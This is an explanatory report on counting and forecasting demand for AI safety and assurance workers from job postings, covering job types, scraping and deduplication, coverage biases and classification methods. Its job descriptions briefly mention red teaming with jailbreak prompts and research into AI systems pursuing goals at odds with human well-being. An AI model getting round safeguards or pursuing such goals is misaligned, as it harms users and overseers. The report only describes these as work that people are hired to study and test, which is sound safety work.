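# Measuring and forecasting demand for AI safety and assurance workers from job postings

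## The jobs being counted and the basic terms of labour demand

AI safety and assurance workers check whether artificial intelligence systems are safe or comply with rules, and act on what they find. Some attack systems to expose their failures. Others measure what the systems can do, audit the organisations that run them, or write and enforce a company's internal rules for using them. No official occupation code isolates this work, so researchers mostly estimate how much of it there is by counting job postings, the public advertisements employers use to recruit. Published counts differ by a factor of up to about a hundred. Some of that spread comes from technique, but much of it comes from earlier decisions about which jobs to include and what one posting represents.

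### What the workers do

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do. In 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Red Team Specialist* to concentrate on cyberattacks. The recruit has to establish what OpenAI's models would let a real attacker do, and whether the safeguards hold against more sophisticated techniques. The work involves testing whether a model refuses what it should without refusing harmless requests, trying jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), and writing software that repeats the tests across models. A model can fail a benchmark without being dangerous, so the red teamer must also judge whether the failure gives an attacker anything not already available elsewhere. The pay is $198,000 to $320,000 a year plus equity.

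Evaluation is the more regular work of measuring what a system can do and how it behaves. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models built by other organizations, was recruiting for this work under the title *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The engineer connects a model to a scaffold (software that lets it use tools and work through many steps), runs it on tasks, reads the transcripts for bugs, and turns the results into graphs and text for developers' safety documents and for regulators. METR wants a strong software engineer above all and lists research understanding as nice to have.

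An AI audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and the auditor needs some independence. In RSI Security's advertisement for an *AI Governance Lead Auditor (ISO/IEC 42001)*, the criteria come from an international standard for how organisations manage their AI. The auditor samples evidence about a client's AI from training to decommissioning and grades each departure from the standard. The duties do not include attacking the model. Much of the advertisement concerns independence. The firm separates its certifying arm from its advisory arm, imposes a cooling-off period before an auditor may examine a former advisory client, and has someone who took no part in the audit decide on the certificate.

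People in AI governance roles set or enforce an organisation's rules for using AI. Macquarie's *AI Governance Manager* (2026) advertises a post in the risk division of a financial group in Sydney. The manager coordinates risk assessments and approvals for the division's AI projects, maintains the documentation, supports the testing of controls and advises colleagues on what the rules require. Macquarie asks for three to five years or more of experience in risk, compliance, business analysis or similar work. Applicants need only be familiar with AI risk concepts and willing to learn more about AI.

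Another type of job is research on model safety. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, which pays $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity, studies how advanced AI might pursue goals at odds with human well-being. The researcher builds worst-case demonstrations, turns them into repeatable evaluations, stress-tests whole products and investigates why protective measures fail. OpenAI prefers candidates with at least four years of experience in red teaming, security research or related work. The post includes much of the work of both a red teamer and an evaluation engineer, so any count by job type needs a rule for classifying such overlaps.

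Job titles are not much help in deciding which jobs to count. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* role requires at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and the duties include managing a bounty programme for outside biologists. July AI's *AI Red Teamer* advertisement is addressed to "writers, storytellers and creative thinkers". Red-teaming jobs can suit hackers, biodefence experts or novelists, but hardly anyone would qualify for all of them.

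Like the duties, the employers vary. OpenAI tests its own products, METR and RSI Security examine other organisations' systems, and Macquarie governs AI that its own staff use. Governments also recruit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* describes a red team that looks for weaknesses in the leading companies' models and reports them to those companies and to officials.

The best available breakdown by employer is in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. It covers AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with high social impact. AI developers placed 645 of the postings, non-governmental organisations 440, public institutions 386 and universities 229. More than half are unclassified, many of them from small companies. Britain's AI Security Institute placed 215 of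 the 386 public postings, so the public-sector figure mostly reflects one employer's recruiting.

### Specialist and embedded roles

All the jobs described so far are specialist jobs, meaning that safety or assurance is the person's main work. In an embedded role, safety or assurance is one duty among several and is missing from the job title. For example, a company lawyer who reviews contracts, answers privacy complaints and also approves new uses of AI holds an embedded role.

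Privacy jobs provide the clearest evidence of how common embedded roles are. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected US privacy postings from LinkedIn and Indeed in the summer of 2025 and kept 1,143. The most common titles were privacy counsel and privacy analyst. More than half of the postings mentioned AI, and the researchers concluded that employers often build AI governance into existing privacy jobs, alongside dedicated posts. However, they counted any posting that contained a phrase such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" anywhere in the job description, and did not measure how accurate this matching was. A company's description of its own machine-learning products would count just as much as a duty to assess them, so the figure is better read as a generous estimate of how many of these jobs are embedded roles.

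A second difficulty is that embedded work can grow without any posting at all. *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance responsibilities. Many of them presumably did so in jobs they already held. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), 57% of the organisations surveyed named privacy as a function that has or will have additional responsibility for AI governance, while 55% named legal, 53% security and 52% information technology. Job postings capture only the part of this work for which employers recruit externally, so they miss the increase when a firm gives the task to its existing lawyers.

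### What "AI safety" means in a job title

Specialists disagree about what AI safety covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They found that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems or for a branch of safety engineering. They favour the simple definition, which would include research on bias, misinformation and privacy. Their argument is about research, but anyone counting jobs has to make the same choice, and the simple definition would count far more postings than the narrower ones.

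Employers also use "safety" for different kinds of work. OpenAI's misalignment researcher works on what the company calls existential risk. Its *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* belongs to a team that covers urgent user-safety, risk and regulatory cases around the clock, which is closer to content moderation and product compliance. Its *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* joins a team that enforces the company's child-safety policies and detects and reviews breaches of them. All three jobs protect people from harm by an AI product, but a training course for one would be of little use for another. Taskify uses the label for data annotation. Its advertisement *AI Safety* is for a "Trust & Safety Specialist" to mark up AI outputs for bias, misinformation and unsafe reasoning.

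The boundary between safety and security is also disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes that safety deals with unintentional failures and security with deliberate attacks. Employers have not organised their teams this way. The British institute has "security" in its name, but one of its red team's three sub-teams studies misalignment, which is a safety problem under this definition, while another tests safeguards against misuse, which is a security problem.

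The count depends heavily on which jobs are included. On the 80,000 Hours board, 314 of the 645 postings from AI developers carry an information-security tag and 239 carry a research tag (a posting can carry both). A researcher who treats information security as a separate trade could therefore exclude nearly half of the developers' postings, while one who includes it would conclude that it is the skill developers most want. Searching titles for "AI safety" would be even worse, because it would find Taskify's annotation job but miss the cyber red teamer, the evaluation engineer, the auditor, the governance manager and the misalignment researcher, whose titles don't contain the phrase.

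### Posting, vacancy, hire and headcount

Even if it were settled which jobs to include, a count of postings would not be a count of jobs. Official US labour statistics separate several quantities that everyday talk about "hiring" combines, and the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* are a good standard to compare postings against.

| Term | What one unit is | How it is measured |
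|---|---|---|
| Job posting | A public advertisement, for one opening, several or none | As a stock (live today) or a flow (new this month) |
| Vacancy | An unfilled job for which the employer is actively recruiting | Stock, on the last business day of the month |
| Hire | A person added to the payroll | Flow, over the whole month |
| Separation | A person who quits, retires, is dismissed or otherwise leaves | Flow, over the whole month |
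| Headcount | A person on the payroll | Stock, in the pay period that includes the 12th |

The bureau counts a vacancy, which it calls a job opening, only if it meets three conditions: a specific position exists and there is work available for it, the work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Many real postings don't meet all three. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed eight entries, four of which were expressions of interest. The red-team one has no specific position behind it. It is addressed to people who "do not see a role listed" that suits them, and the institute promises to contact them if one arises.

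Including expressions of interest affects some totals more than others. 80,000 Hours kept them in its analysis because it believed there were very few. If, hypothetically, half of the institute's 215 postings had been expressions of interest, removing them would lower the overall count by about 3% and the count for public institutions by more than a quarter.

RSI Security's auditor posting describes real work, but the firm offers it on a contract or project basis, with only the possibility of a permanent post, and the bureau excludes positions that outside contractors or consultants will fill. The bureau's employment figures also exclude self-employed people unless they have incorporated. An official count of vacancies could therefore miss a fair amount of audit work that a count of postings includes.

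The terms also differ in timing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a candidate who accepts an offer on the 20th and will start the following month. At the end of the month, the job is no longer a vacancy but is not yet a hire. The advertisement may still be online at that point.

A stock is a quantity at a moment and a flow is a quantity over a period, and confusing them can produce a spurious trend. When conditions are steady, the two are linked by a simple product:

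vacancies open at any moment = new vacancies per month × average months each stays open

Suppose employers open 20 evaluation jobs a month and take three months to fill each one. A correct count would be 60 vacancies on any given day, or 240 over a year. If good candidates become scarce and each job takes six months to fill, the daily count eventually doubles to 120, although employers are creating no more jobs and making no more hires than before. A rising stock of postings can therefore mean growing demand or slower recruitment, and readers cannot tell which from the stock alone.

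Headcount changes by hires minus separations, so a team that hires ten people, perhaps through ten advertisements, and loses eight has grown by two.

### Demand, need and supply

Demand here means the labour that employers are trying to recruit at the pay and on the terms they offer. Need is the amount of work that society would require for AI systems to be adequately checked, which depends on the standard of adequacy someone chooses and on who would pay. METR's advertisement shows the difference. METR writes there that its evaluations do not yet run with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require, and that many of its ambitions depend on running far more of them. This describes a need for more evaluation work, but only the post that METR has the money to advertise counts as demand.

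Supply is the number of people who could do the work and would take it on the terms offered. For assurance, the most important group within it is qualified overseers, people able to judge an AI system's safety or compliance, but no agreed credential defines who qualifies. Employers' requirements are flexible. RSI Security prefers auditors certified in the AI standard but will consider people with credentials in older standards for information security or quality management, if they have experience of AI governance and are willing to become certified in the AI standard. OpenAI's cyber red teamer role is open to people from either security or model evaluation who have a working knowledge of the other field. Supply therefore includes people who have never held an AI safety job, and its size depends on how much retraining employers will accept.

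Existing counts of the "AI workforce" do not fill the gap. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that the term's meaning varies widely by context, and bases its own measure on jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. Its 2026 report applied that definition to US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. The definition is sensible for counting people who build AI systems, but it would exclude Macquarie's governance manager and RSI Security's auditor, and METR's engineer is a borderline case.

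Different users of these numbers need different quantities. Training programmes want to know which skills employers will pay for. The 80,000 Hours analysis grew out of that question, and its author concluded that current programmes concentrate too much on producing researchers. Funders of such programmes need to know supply as well as demand, because a shortage of applicants and a shortage of paid posts call for different grants. A regulator planning a duty to audit has to compare the need for workers with the supply, but current postings show only what employers wanted before the duty existed. Forecasters sometimes treat hiring as a sign of how seriously a developer takes safety. They need safety's share of all postings as well as the raw count, because a company whose safety postings double while its other postings triple is putting a smaller share of its recruiting into safety.

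## Collecting job postings and what the collection misses

Large counts of job postings usually use a database that a private company built by copying advertisements from the web. According to *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), academics most often use data from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies. An advertisement goes through several steps before it enters such a database, and jobs can be lost or counted more than once along the way.

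### From web page to database

The first step is scraping, in which programs called spiders visit websites and copy the job advertisements. Lightcast writes a spider for each site and sends it most often to sites whose listings change most, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. The site of a small evaluation charity that advertises twice a year may therefore be visited less often, or not at all. Spiders also can't get past passwords. Source sites sometimes break, which can lower the totals, according to Lightcast's *Labour Insight™*. Scraping can also create false peaks. *Understanding Online Job Ads Data* (Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov, 2014) notes that a spider sent out every two weeks produces a spike every two weeks, and that a small website can cause another by starting to copy a large job board.

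Employers and recruiters place the same advertisement on many sites, so the next step is to remove duplicates. Lightcast's spiders skip advertisements they have already collected from the same site. The company then compares new advertisements across sites by standardised title, employer and location, and discards any that repeat a posting first found in the past 60 days. Together these steps remove up to 80% of what it collects. Because of the 60-day limit, a job that an employer reposts on different sites all year counts six times. An evaluation job that takes six months to fill could therefore count as three postings, but two separate red-teaming jobs with the same title, employer and city could count as one.

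The exact rule matters more in some countries than in others. When Lightcast refined its 60-day rule, New Zealand's total fell by 15% and Australia's by 5%, while Britain's and Germany's rose by more than 2%. Lightcast also changed its deduplication in the United States in November 2023, which moved the yearly totals by at most slightly more than 1%.

Software then picks out the employer, place, date and pay, but many advertisements don't contain all four. In Australia and New Zealand in 2019, only half of Lightcast's listings included an employer's name and 22% included pay. A researcher who searches by employer name, using a list of known AI developers and evaluators, will miss every listing without a name. Lightcast also assigns most subsidiaries to their parent company, so it may count an AI lab's jobs under the larger group that owns the lab. If an advertisement names several cities,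 Lightcast keeps only the first, so a job on offer in either London or San Francisco counts towards only one country's total, though the world total is unaffected.

The date when an advertisement expires affects how many jobs appear to be open. Lightcast treats a single advertisement as expired after 60 days at most. In the earlier example of 20 new evaluation jobs a month, slower recruitment doubled the number of open jobs from 60 to 120. With one advertisement per job, the 60-day limit would keep the database's count at about 40 both before and after the slowdown.

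Job titles vary so much that data providers standardise them. Martinez and Musser (2020), in *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, studied US postings that mentioned both AI and cybersecurity skills. The ten most common titles covered 6.5% of these postings in the original wording and 24.9% after Burning Glass standardised them. Standardising can remove detail. Lightcast, for example, shortens "Data Science Manager, Messenger" to "Data Science Manager". The same treatment could reduce METR's "Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution" to "Member of Technical Staff", removing the only words that identify the work. Searching the original titles is therefore safer for rare assurance jobs.

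The last step is to tag each posting with skills. Lightcast finds 13 per posting on average and uses the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Tags can be wrong, and they can also change, because the company reruns its latest classifiers over the whole archive every month. When it introduced the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could tag older postings with it too. This keeps definitions consistent over time, but two researchers who download the 2023 postings on different dates can get different counts. Outsiders will often be unable to find out why, because the data are not public, as Lightcast's research director O'Kane acknowledges in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*.

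### What each kind of source contains

Lightcast aims for broad coverage, so its counts depend heavily on how well it removes duplicates. The National Labor Exchange, a US database that draws on employers and state job banks, is smaller. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* reports a 2019 comparison by University of Virginia researchers, who found 24% more advertisements in Burning Glass's data than in the Exchange's for the same region and period. Some of the extra advertisements could be duplicates that were not removed, so the larger total does not necessarily mean better coverage.

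Data from Indeed and LinkedIn cover only the postings on each platform. Indeed's postings include advertisements that employers place directly and others that it gathers from elsewhere. An employer that recruits through its own site and a specialist mailing list may be missing from both platforms. A researcher who combines data from the two platforms also has to remove duplicates.

Staff choose the listings on a hand-curated board such as 80,000 Hours. Few irrelevant jobs get in, but the total depends on which employers the staff follow and what they consider valuable. An AI governance post at a bank is unlikely to be listed. The board is good for studying specialist employers, but it will badly undercount assurance work in the wider economy. Its total can also rise because the staff have widened their search.

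Direct archives copy only employers' own career pages. Boehnke, Zhan and colleagues, in *Job Postings for Working At Home/Remote Work*, used one called LinkUp, which indexes more than 60,000 US employer websites and goes back to 2007. This approach avoids most reposts by recruiters and job boards. It is probably the cleanest way to follow a known group of AI developers and evaluators over time, though it misses employers that the archive doesn't index. LinkUp's coverage, like Lightcast's, has grown, so a rise in its raw totals doesn't necessarily mean that employers posted more jobs.

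### When the collection grows

The number of postings in a database is the number employers placed multiplied by the share the provider collected. Suppose employers place 1,000 assurance postings in each of two years, and the provider collects 60% of them in the first year and 75% in the second. The count rises 25%, from 600 to 750, with no change in demand.

The number of websites scraped might seem to be a measure of coverage, but the published figures don't form a consistent series:

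- Carnevale and colleagues gave more than 15,000 for Burning Glass in 2014.
- Martinez and Musser gave more than 45,000 in 2020, as did *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).
- *Complement or substitute?* (2024) gives over 65,000 for a set of postings from 2018 to 2023, while on Lightcast's *Job Postings* page the same number refers to websites worldwide.
- Lightcast (2025) gives more than 160,000 in a global report.
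- Lightcast's methodology now gives over 220,000, but these are "current and historical" sources, so the figure probably includes sites it no longer scrapes.

Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from counting more countries and dead sites. The number of sites is also a poor guide to the number of jobs, because a new site full of reposts should add nothing once duplicates are removed, while one large employer's career page can add thousands.

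Lightcast's notices to customers are better evidence of series breaks, which are jumps caused by changes in how the data are collected or defined. Lightcast's *Global Job Posting Start Month* lists expansions of its US sources in 2013, 2018 and 2025. In June and July 2025, Lightcast increased its US totals by restoring one job board, adding several specialist boards and scraping companies' recruitment systems more thoroughly. In January 2026, it added US postings without a specific state and improved how it assigns postings to cities. Lightcast (2026) projected that this would raise each month's US total by about 5% from January 2023 onward. If the earlier months were left unchanged, the series now has an artificial step just after the release of ChatGPT, and readers could easily mistake it for an effect of generative AI. Postings without a state probably include many remote jobs, so the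 step could be larger for technology work.

Lightcast made a similar revision to its data for other countries and told customers that year-on-year trends remained consistent, but its own estimates suggest that the trends changed in some countries. In Spain, the revision raised the 2024 total by 8% and the 2025 total by 20%. If the old data had shown no growth between those years, the new data would show 11% growth (1.20 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.11).

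Lightcast recommends using percentages rather than absolute numbers. Its listings for Australia and New Zealand doubled between 2012 and 2019, but the company cautions that job openings did not necessarily double. *By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025) reports the share of US postings that mention AI skills, which rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 1.7% in 2024. Growth in coverage does not change this share if coverage of AI jobs and of all other jobs grows at the same rate.

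The method fails when new sources differ from old ones. Suppose 500 of 100,000 postings, or 0.5%, are for assurance work. The provider then adds technology job boards with 5,000 postings, 200 of them for assurance. The share rises to 0.67%, although no employer has created a job. Shares also depend on hiring elsewhere in the economy. If all other hiring falls by a fifth while assurance hiring stays level, the assurance share rises by about a quarter.

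A researcher can guard against this by following only the websites or employers that were in the data throughout. But this excludes new organisations, and many of the important employers in assurance are new, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which dates only from 2023. A researcher can also compare places within the same database. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers' skill requirements rose more in metropolitan areas that the Great Recession hit hard than in other areas. A nationwide improvement in scraping would affect both groups and largely cancel out. Researchers could use the same design to compare a state that introduces a duty to audit AI with states that don't.

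### Comparisons with official vacancy surveys

Burning Glass estimated that its data captured about 85% of the vacancies in the official US Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) in 2016. Burning Glass counted a posting only in the month it first appeared, while JOLTS counts a vacancy in every month it stays open, so the company scaled up its new postings using the ratio of new to active advertisements in another database, Help Wanted OnLine. The accuracy of the 85% estimate therefore depends on how well that ratio fits Burning Glass's own postings.

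Lightcast now gives a much higher figure, an average of 99.1% of JOLTS since 2013. But large errors can offset each other, so a total close to 100% does not mean that the data include nearly every vacancy. Lightcast's *Exploring Job Posting Strategies by Industry* reports that employers post nursing jobs about five times over. Accommodation and food services, by contrast, had just over a million vacancies around May 2018 and fewer than 700,000 postings. Single platforms cover much less of the market. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) cites an estimate that CareerBuilder, a large US job board, had 35% of the country's vacancies.

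Postings also represent some occupations better than others. Across US states, the correlation between Burning Glass's postings and official employment was 98%, but across occupations it was only about 62%, with management, computing and healthcare jobs over-represented. Employment is an imperfect benchmark because occupations with high turnover need more advertisements per worker, but the OECD found a similar pattern using official vacancy data. *How well do online job postings match national sources in large English speaking countries?* (2024) concludes that Lightcast's data for Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States match the official figures considerably better by region than by occupation or industry.

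Online postings over-represent professional jobs, mainly because employers advertise those jobs online, while restaurants and builders rely more on word of mouth and signs in windows. Carnevale and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 60% to 70% of all US openings appeared online, but 80% to 90% of those that required at least a bachelor's degree. Most assurance jobs presumably require a degree, so using the overall rate to adjust for openings missing from the count would probably give too high an estimate. For 1,000 assurance postings, 65% coverage implies about 1,540 openings, while 85% implies about 1,180. Assurance's share of postings will also overstate its share of vacancies, by about 30% on the same figures (85 ÷ 65 ≈ 1.31).

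Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) found that Indeed's data over-represented construction in all eight countries it examined. Burning Glass's data under-represented construction. Indeed's data also tended to under-represent finance and over-represent professional services, so they might include too few AI governance jobs at banks and too many at consultancies. Indeed also compared the occupational mix of its postings with that of new hires. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, but were 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain.

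Weighting can correct part of the over-representation of some occupations in online postings. Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021), in *Burning Glass Technologies data use in policy relevant analysis*, compared the company's postings with official employment by occupation in six countries from 2010 to 2019. They judged the data useful and proposed weights to make them representative by occupation and country. An over-represented occupation gets a weight below one. But without a separate code for assurance work, a posting for an AI evaluator that the database classes under software developers gets the same weight as every other posting in that group. If evaluation jobs are harder to find online than ordinary programming jobs, a weight below one makes the undercount worse.

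A more basic problem is that the jobs employers advertise online are not a random sample of all jobs. *Analyzing Non-Random Selectivity in Online Job Advertisements Using Eurostat Benchmark Data* (Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica, 2026) examines this problem using official European data and sample-selection models, which estimate how likely a job is to enter the data. Nobody can yet do this directly for AI assurance, because no official survey counts its vacancies. Existing tests show that postings follow the labour market as a whole fairly well, but the errors could still be large for a group of a few thousand jobs.

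### How the gaps affect counts of assurance work

Small evaluation nonprofits are probably under-represented in the broad databases. Burning Glass found that jobs not posted online were usually at small businesses, and small organisations can also recruit through personal contacts. A curated board has the opposite bias, because its curators seek out these employers. Non-governmental organisations account for 12% of the 80,000 Hours postings, surely far above their economy-wide share of assurance jobs.

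Job postings can undercount or overcount government jobs. Web crawlers miss jobs on password-protected sites, and one public recruitment campaign may fill several jobs, which lowers the count. Expressions of interest raise it. Counting jobs by type of employer would also understate how much assurance work the government pays for, because it would put contractors' jobs in the private sector. CACI, a US government contractor, placed 3,736 of the AI and cybersecurity postings in Martinez and Musser's data between 2010 and 2019, more than any other employer. The two researchers noted that many of the top employers do substantial government work.

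Job posting counts are more likely to overcount consultancy jobs than undercount them. If a firm advertises one AI assurance job separately in ten cities, the job can be counted ten times because the locations differ. If a recruitment agency also advertises the job under its own name, that posting can be counted too because the employer doesn't match. But a single advertisement that lists all ten cities counts once, even if the firm wants to hire someone in each.

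Some gig platforms, which pay people by the task, recruit red teamers and annotators. Lightcast classes gig-economy items with spam and removes them, so its data will undercount these workers, possibly by a lot. Counts from other sources may include the advertisements, but one advertisement can recruit hundreds of testers or only a few. Leaving out gig work is reasonable when counting permanent professional jobs, but it is a serious omission when estimating how many people attack AI systems for pay.

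Outside the English-speaking countries, the databases probably undercount assurance jobs and may exaggerate their growth. Lightcast says its scraping has been consistent only since January 2023 in China and Switzerland, and only since April 2024 in Chile, the United Arab Emirates and India. It was still adding sources in Japan and South Korea. Many professional advertisements in India are in English, so language does not fully explain the late coverage. In November 2025, Lightcast also replaced the software that tags skills in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch postings, and told users to expect shifts in the results. A rise in AI skills in those languages around that date could come from the new software. European researchers can check the totals against official statistics. For China, *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) reports that there is no representative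 survey comparable to JOLTS, so the size of the undercount there is unknown.

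## Deciding which postings are safety or assurance work

Once the advertisements are in a database, a researcher needs a rule for picking out the ones that belong in the count. The simplest rule searches titles or descriptions for a phrase. A broader one uses a basket of skill keywords, and a more elaborate one trains a text classifier, a program that learns from postings people have already labelled. Every rule makes two kinds of mistake: it flags some postings that don't belong (false positives) and misses some that do. Three measures describe these mistakes:

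- Precision is the share of flagged postings that truly belong.
- Recall is the share of the postings that truly belong that the rule flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of the postings that don't belong that the rule flags anyway.

A rule can have a very low false positive rate and still have low precision, because postings for other jobs, such as cook, nurse or driver, far outnumber safety and assurance postings.

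### Searching titles and phrases

A title search is quick and easy to repeat, but titles leave out much of the work. Only 68 of the privacy postings that Yener and colleagues analysed had "AI" in the title, so a title search would have found about one in nine of the postings that mention AI. The researchers warn that studies based on titles alone may overlook technical privacy work in legal, compliance and governance jobs.

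Their own rule required a privacy term in the title and an explicit privacy responsibility in the description. This removed advertisements that mention privacy only in an equal-opportunity statement, but some unrelated ones seem to have got through. When software grouped the postings by vocabulary, the typical words of one group, about 1% of the total, included "trust", "fiduciary", "insurance" and "estate". The researchers labelled the group "Data Stewardship", but the words suggest jobs managing family trusts. A search for "trust and safety" is likely to have similar problems.

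Searching the full description finds more, but it still misses work that employers describe in other words. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) used a list of phrases to find requests for collaboration and communication skills in 500 machine-learning postings, then compared the matches with labels from two people and a language model. Precision was about 99% for both skills, but recall was 78% for collaboration and 73% for communication. Many employers asked for communication skills without using the word, for example by seeking someone who could "explain solutions to stakeholders". Safety duties are probably at least as hard to find, since employers have had less time to agree on terms for them.

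The 99% precision also overstates how well a phrase search would work for a rare job. Nearly nine in ten of the postings asked for collaboration, so flagging every posting would have given 89% precision. The published figures imply that the phrases wrongly flagged five of the 57 postings that didn't ask for collaboration, a false positive rate of about 9%. At that rate, a search of a million postings that included 500 assurance jobs would produce about 90,000 false positives.

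Some of the errors come from words with several meanings. Azamnouri and colleagues had to exclude "communication protocols" and "GPU-to-GPU communication", which concern machines. Assurance terms are even more ambiguous. "Safety" can mean workplace, food or patient safety. "Red team" also describes ordinary network-security work, "evaluation" can mean a staff appraisal, and "alignment" often means agreement between departments.

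### Baskets of skill keywords

A keyword basket is a long list of terms, any of which can qualify a posting. Lightcast counts a job as an AI job if it requires any of more than 300 listed AI skills. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) used similar baskets, with 72 keywords for AI, 30 for ethics and 58 for governance, though a contract with Lightcast prevents the researchers from publishing the final lists. Baskets catch more varied wording than a single phrase does, and they pick up new tools quickly. But CSET points out that one incidental skill is enough to qualify a job, so the totals include jobs that only involve using AI tools.

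In October 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab published a study of what employers mean when they mention AI. The lab searched several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 keywords and extracted the words around each match. Topic-modelling software, which groups texts with similar vocabulary, found 27 themes, which the researchers merged into five categories. They put each posting in the category that fitted it best, or in none.

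About 52% of the postings that mentioned AI were mainly about building AI or using it directly. Roughly a quarter had no clear theme, and many of these made only a vague reference to AI, such as an invitation to be "part of the next great AI growth story". Another 13.6% mentioned AI because the employer used it in recruitment. Recruitment tools accounted for 95% of the AI mentions in food preparation and service jobs, and around 70% in nursing and medical-technician jobs. Of the postings for driving jobs that mentioned AI, 47% referred to software that matches lorries with loads.

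These percentages are approximate, because the method forces each posting into a single category and the researchers grouped some mentions of patient care with recruitment tools. The 52% also combines engineers who build models with marketing staff who write prompts. But the study is strong evidence against treating a mention of AI as a description of the job. For example, a search for postings that contain both "AI" and "safety" would count a restaurant's posting for a line cook if it sent applicants to an AI chatbot and required a food-safety certificate.

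One way to reduce false positives is to require more keyword matches per posting. *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks* (2026) started from 590 AI keywords and kept only postings with at least three matches. This rule would probably remove an irrelevant posting, such as one for a line cook. But it would also remove a long posting for a company lawyer that contains one sentence about approving new uses of AI, so it is a poor rule for finding embedded roles.

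Another method is to remove boilerplate before searching. *Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies* (2025) used a language model to label a sample of text passages as relevant to the job or not, then trained a smaller classifier on those labels to strip company descriptions and application instructions from the rest. This matters a great deal for AI developers' postings, because a company that describes its mission as safe AI may do so even in advertisements for accountants.

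Standard form fields can also cause errors. After the pandemic, many postings gained a "remote work" field, and the keyword search in *Pay and Beyond* (2025) counted many postings as remote jobs even though the field was filled in with "no". A field labelled "safety-sensitive position" could inflate a count of safety jobs in the same way.

### Training a classifier: the CSET study

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) describes CSET's classifier, the best documented in this area. It was trained to find AI development jobs, not safety jobs, but a researcher could use the same procedure for safety work.

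They began with 56,000 US postings from Lightcast. Some came from a random sample of all postings and the rest from a random sample of postings that mentioned AI or machine learning. Experts read the titles and descriptions of 1,023 postings, paying particular attention to the duties, and labelled 230 of them as AI development. They used this matrix for difficult cases:

| Does the role directly contribute to the technical development of AI systems? | Requires technical AI skills | May require them | Does not require them |
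|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Include | Include | Include |
| Maybe | Include | Exclude | Exclude |
| No | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |

The matrix is looser than CSET's written definition, which requires both specialised skills and a direct contribution. The matrix includes roles with no technical AI skills if their contribution is direct.

METR's evaluation engineer would probably count under the matrix, because CSET lists model benchmarking as a specialised skill, so an answer of "maybe" to the other question is enough. CSET's total therefore includes some assurance workers and omits others, such as RSI Security's auditor, so it cannot be used as an upper or lower limit on the number of assurance jobs.

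About a thousand labels were too few to train the classifier well, so Rathinam and Kinoshita wrote more than 60 labelling rules. Some rules used keywords, counting the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" as evidence for AI development and a title such as "attorney" as evidence against it. Others used a language model to make finer distinctions, such as between a business analyst who helps develop an AI product and one who builds dashboards. Software called Snorkel Flow compared where the rules agreed and disagreed, and provisionally labelled 50,000 postings. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict those labels.

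Anyone adapting this procedure to count assurance work would have to rewrite the rules. The "attorney" rule makes sense for counting AI development jobs, but here it would remove many of the lawyers who do AI governance.

The classifier labeled about 1.6 million of 484.6 million US postings from January 2010 to February 2026 as AI development jobs, or 0.3%. In 2025, it labeled 331,445 this way, or 0.8% of that year's postings. It included 94% of the postings for machine-learning engineers but only 52% of those for data scientists. One machine-learning engineer job that it excluded mainly involved building mapping software with sensor data.

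CSET's older method counted every posting in a chosen set of occupations. On the same data, it classed 80 million postings as AI jobs, about one in six of all US postings and 50 times as many as the classifier found. Most of the gap comes from how the two methods define an AI job. Counting by occupation measures the pool of people who might do AI work, including data scientists who don't, while the classifier is designed to identify jobs that involve building AI.

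### Checking the classifier's test

Rathinam and Kinoshita tested the classifier on 108 hand-labelled postings and reported an F1 of 91.7%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Their text gives 45 AI development postings in the test, but their results table prints 63 for that group and 45 for the others. The percentages show that the table has the two numbers the wrong way round. The reported recall of 95.6% is 43 out of 45, and no whole number out of 63 gives that figure. The other percentages then fit exactly:

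| | Flagged as AI development | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | 43 | 2 | 45 |
| Other jobs | 7 | 56 | 63 |

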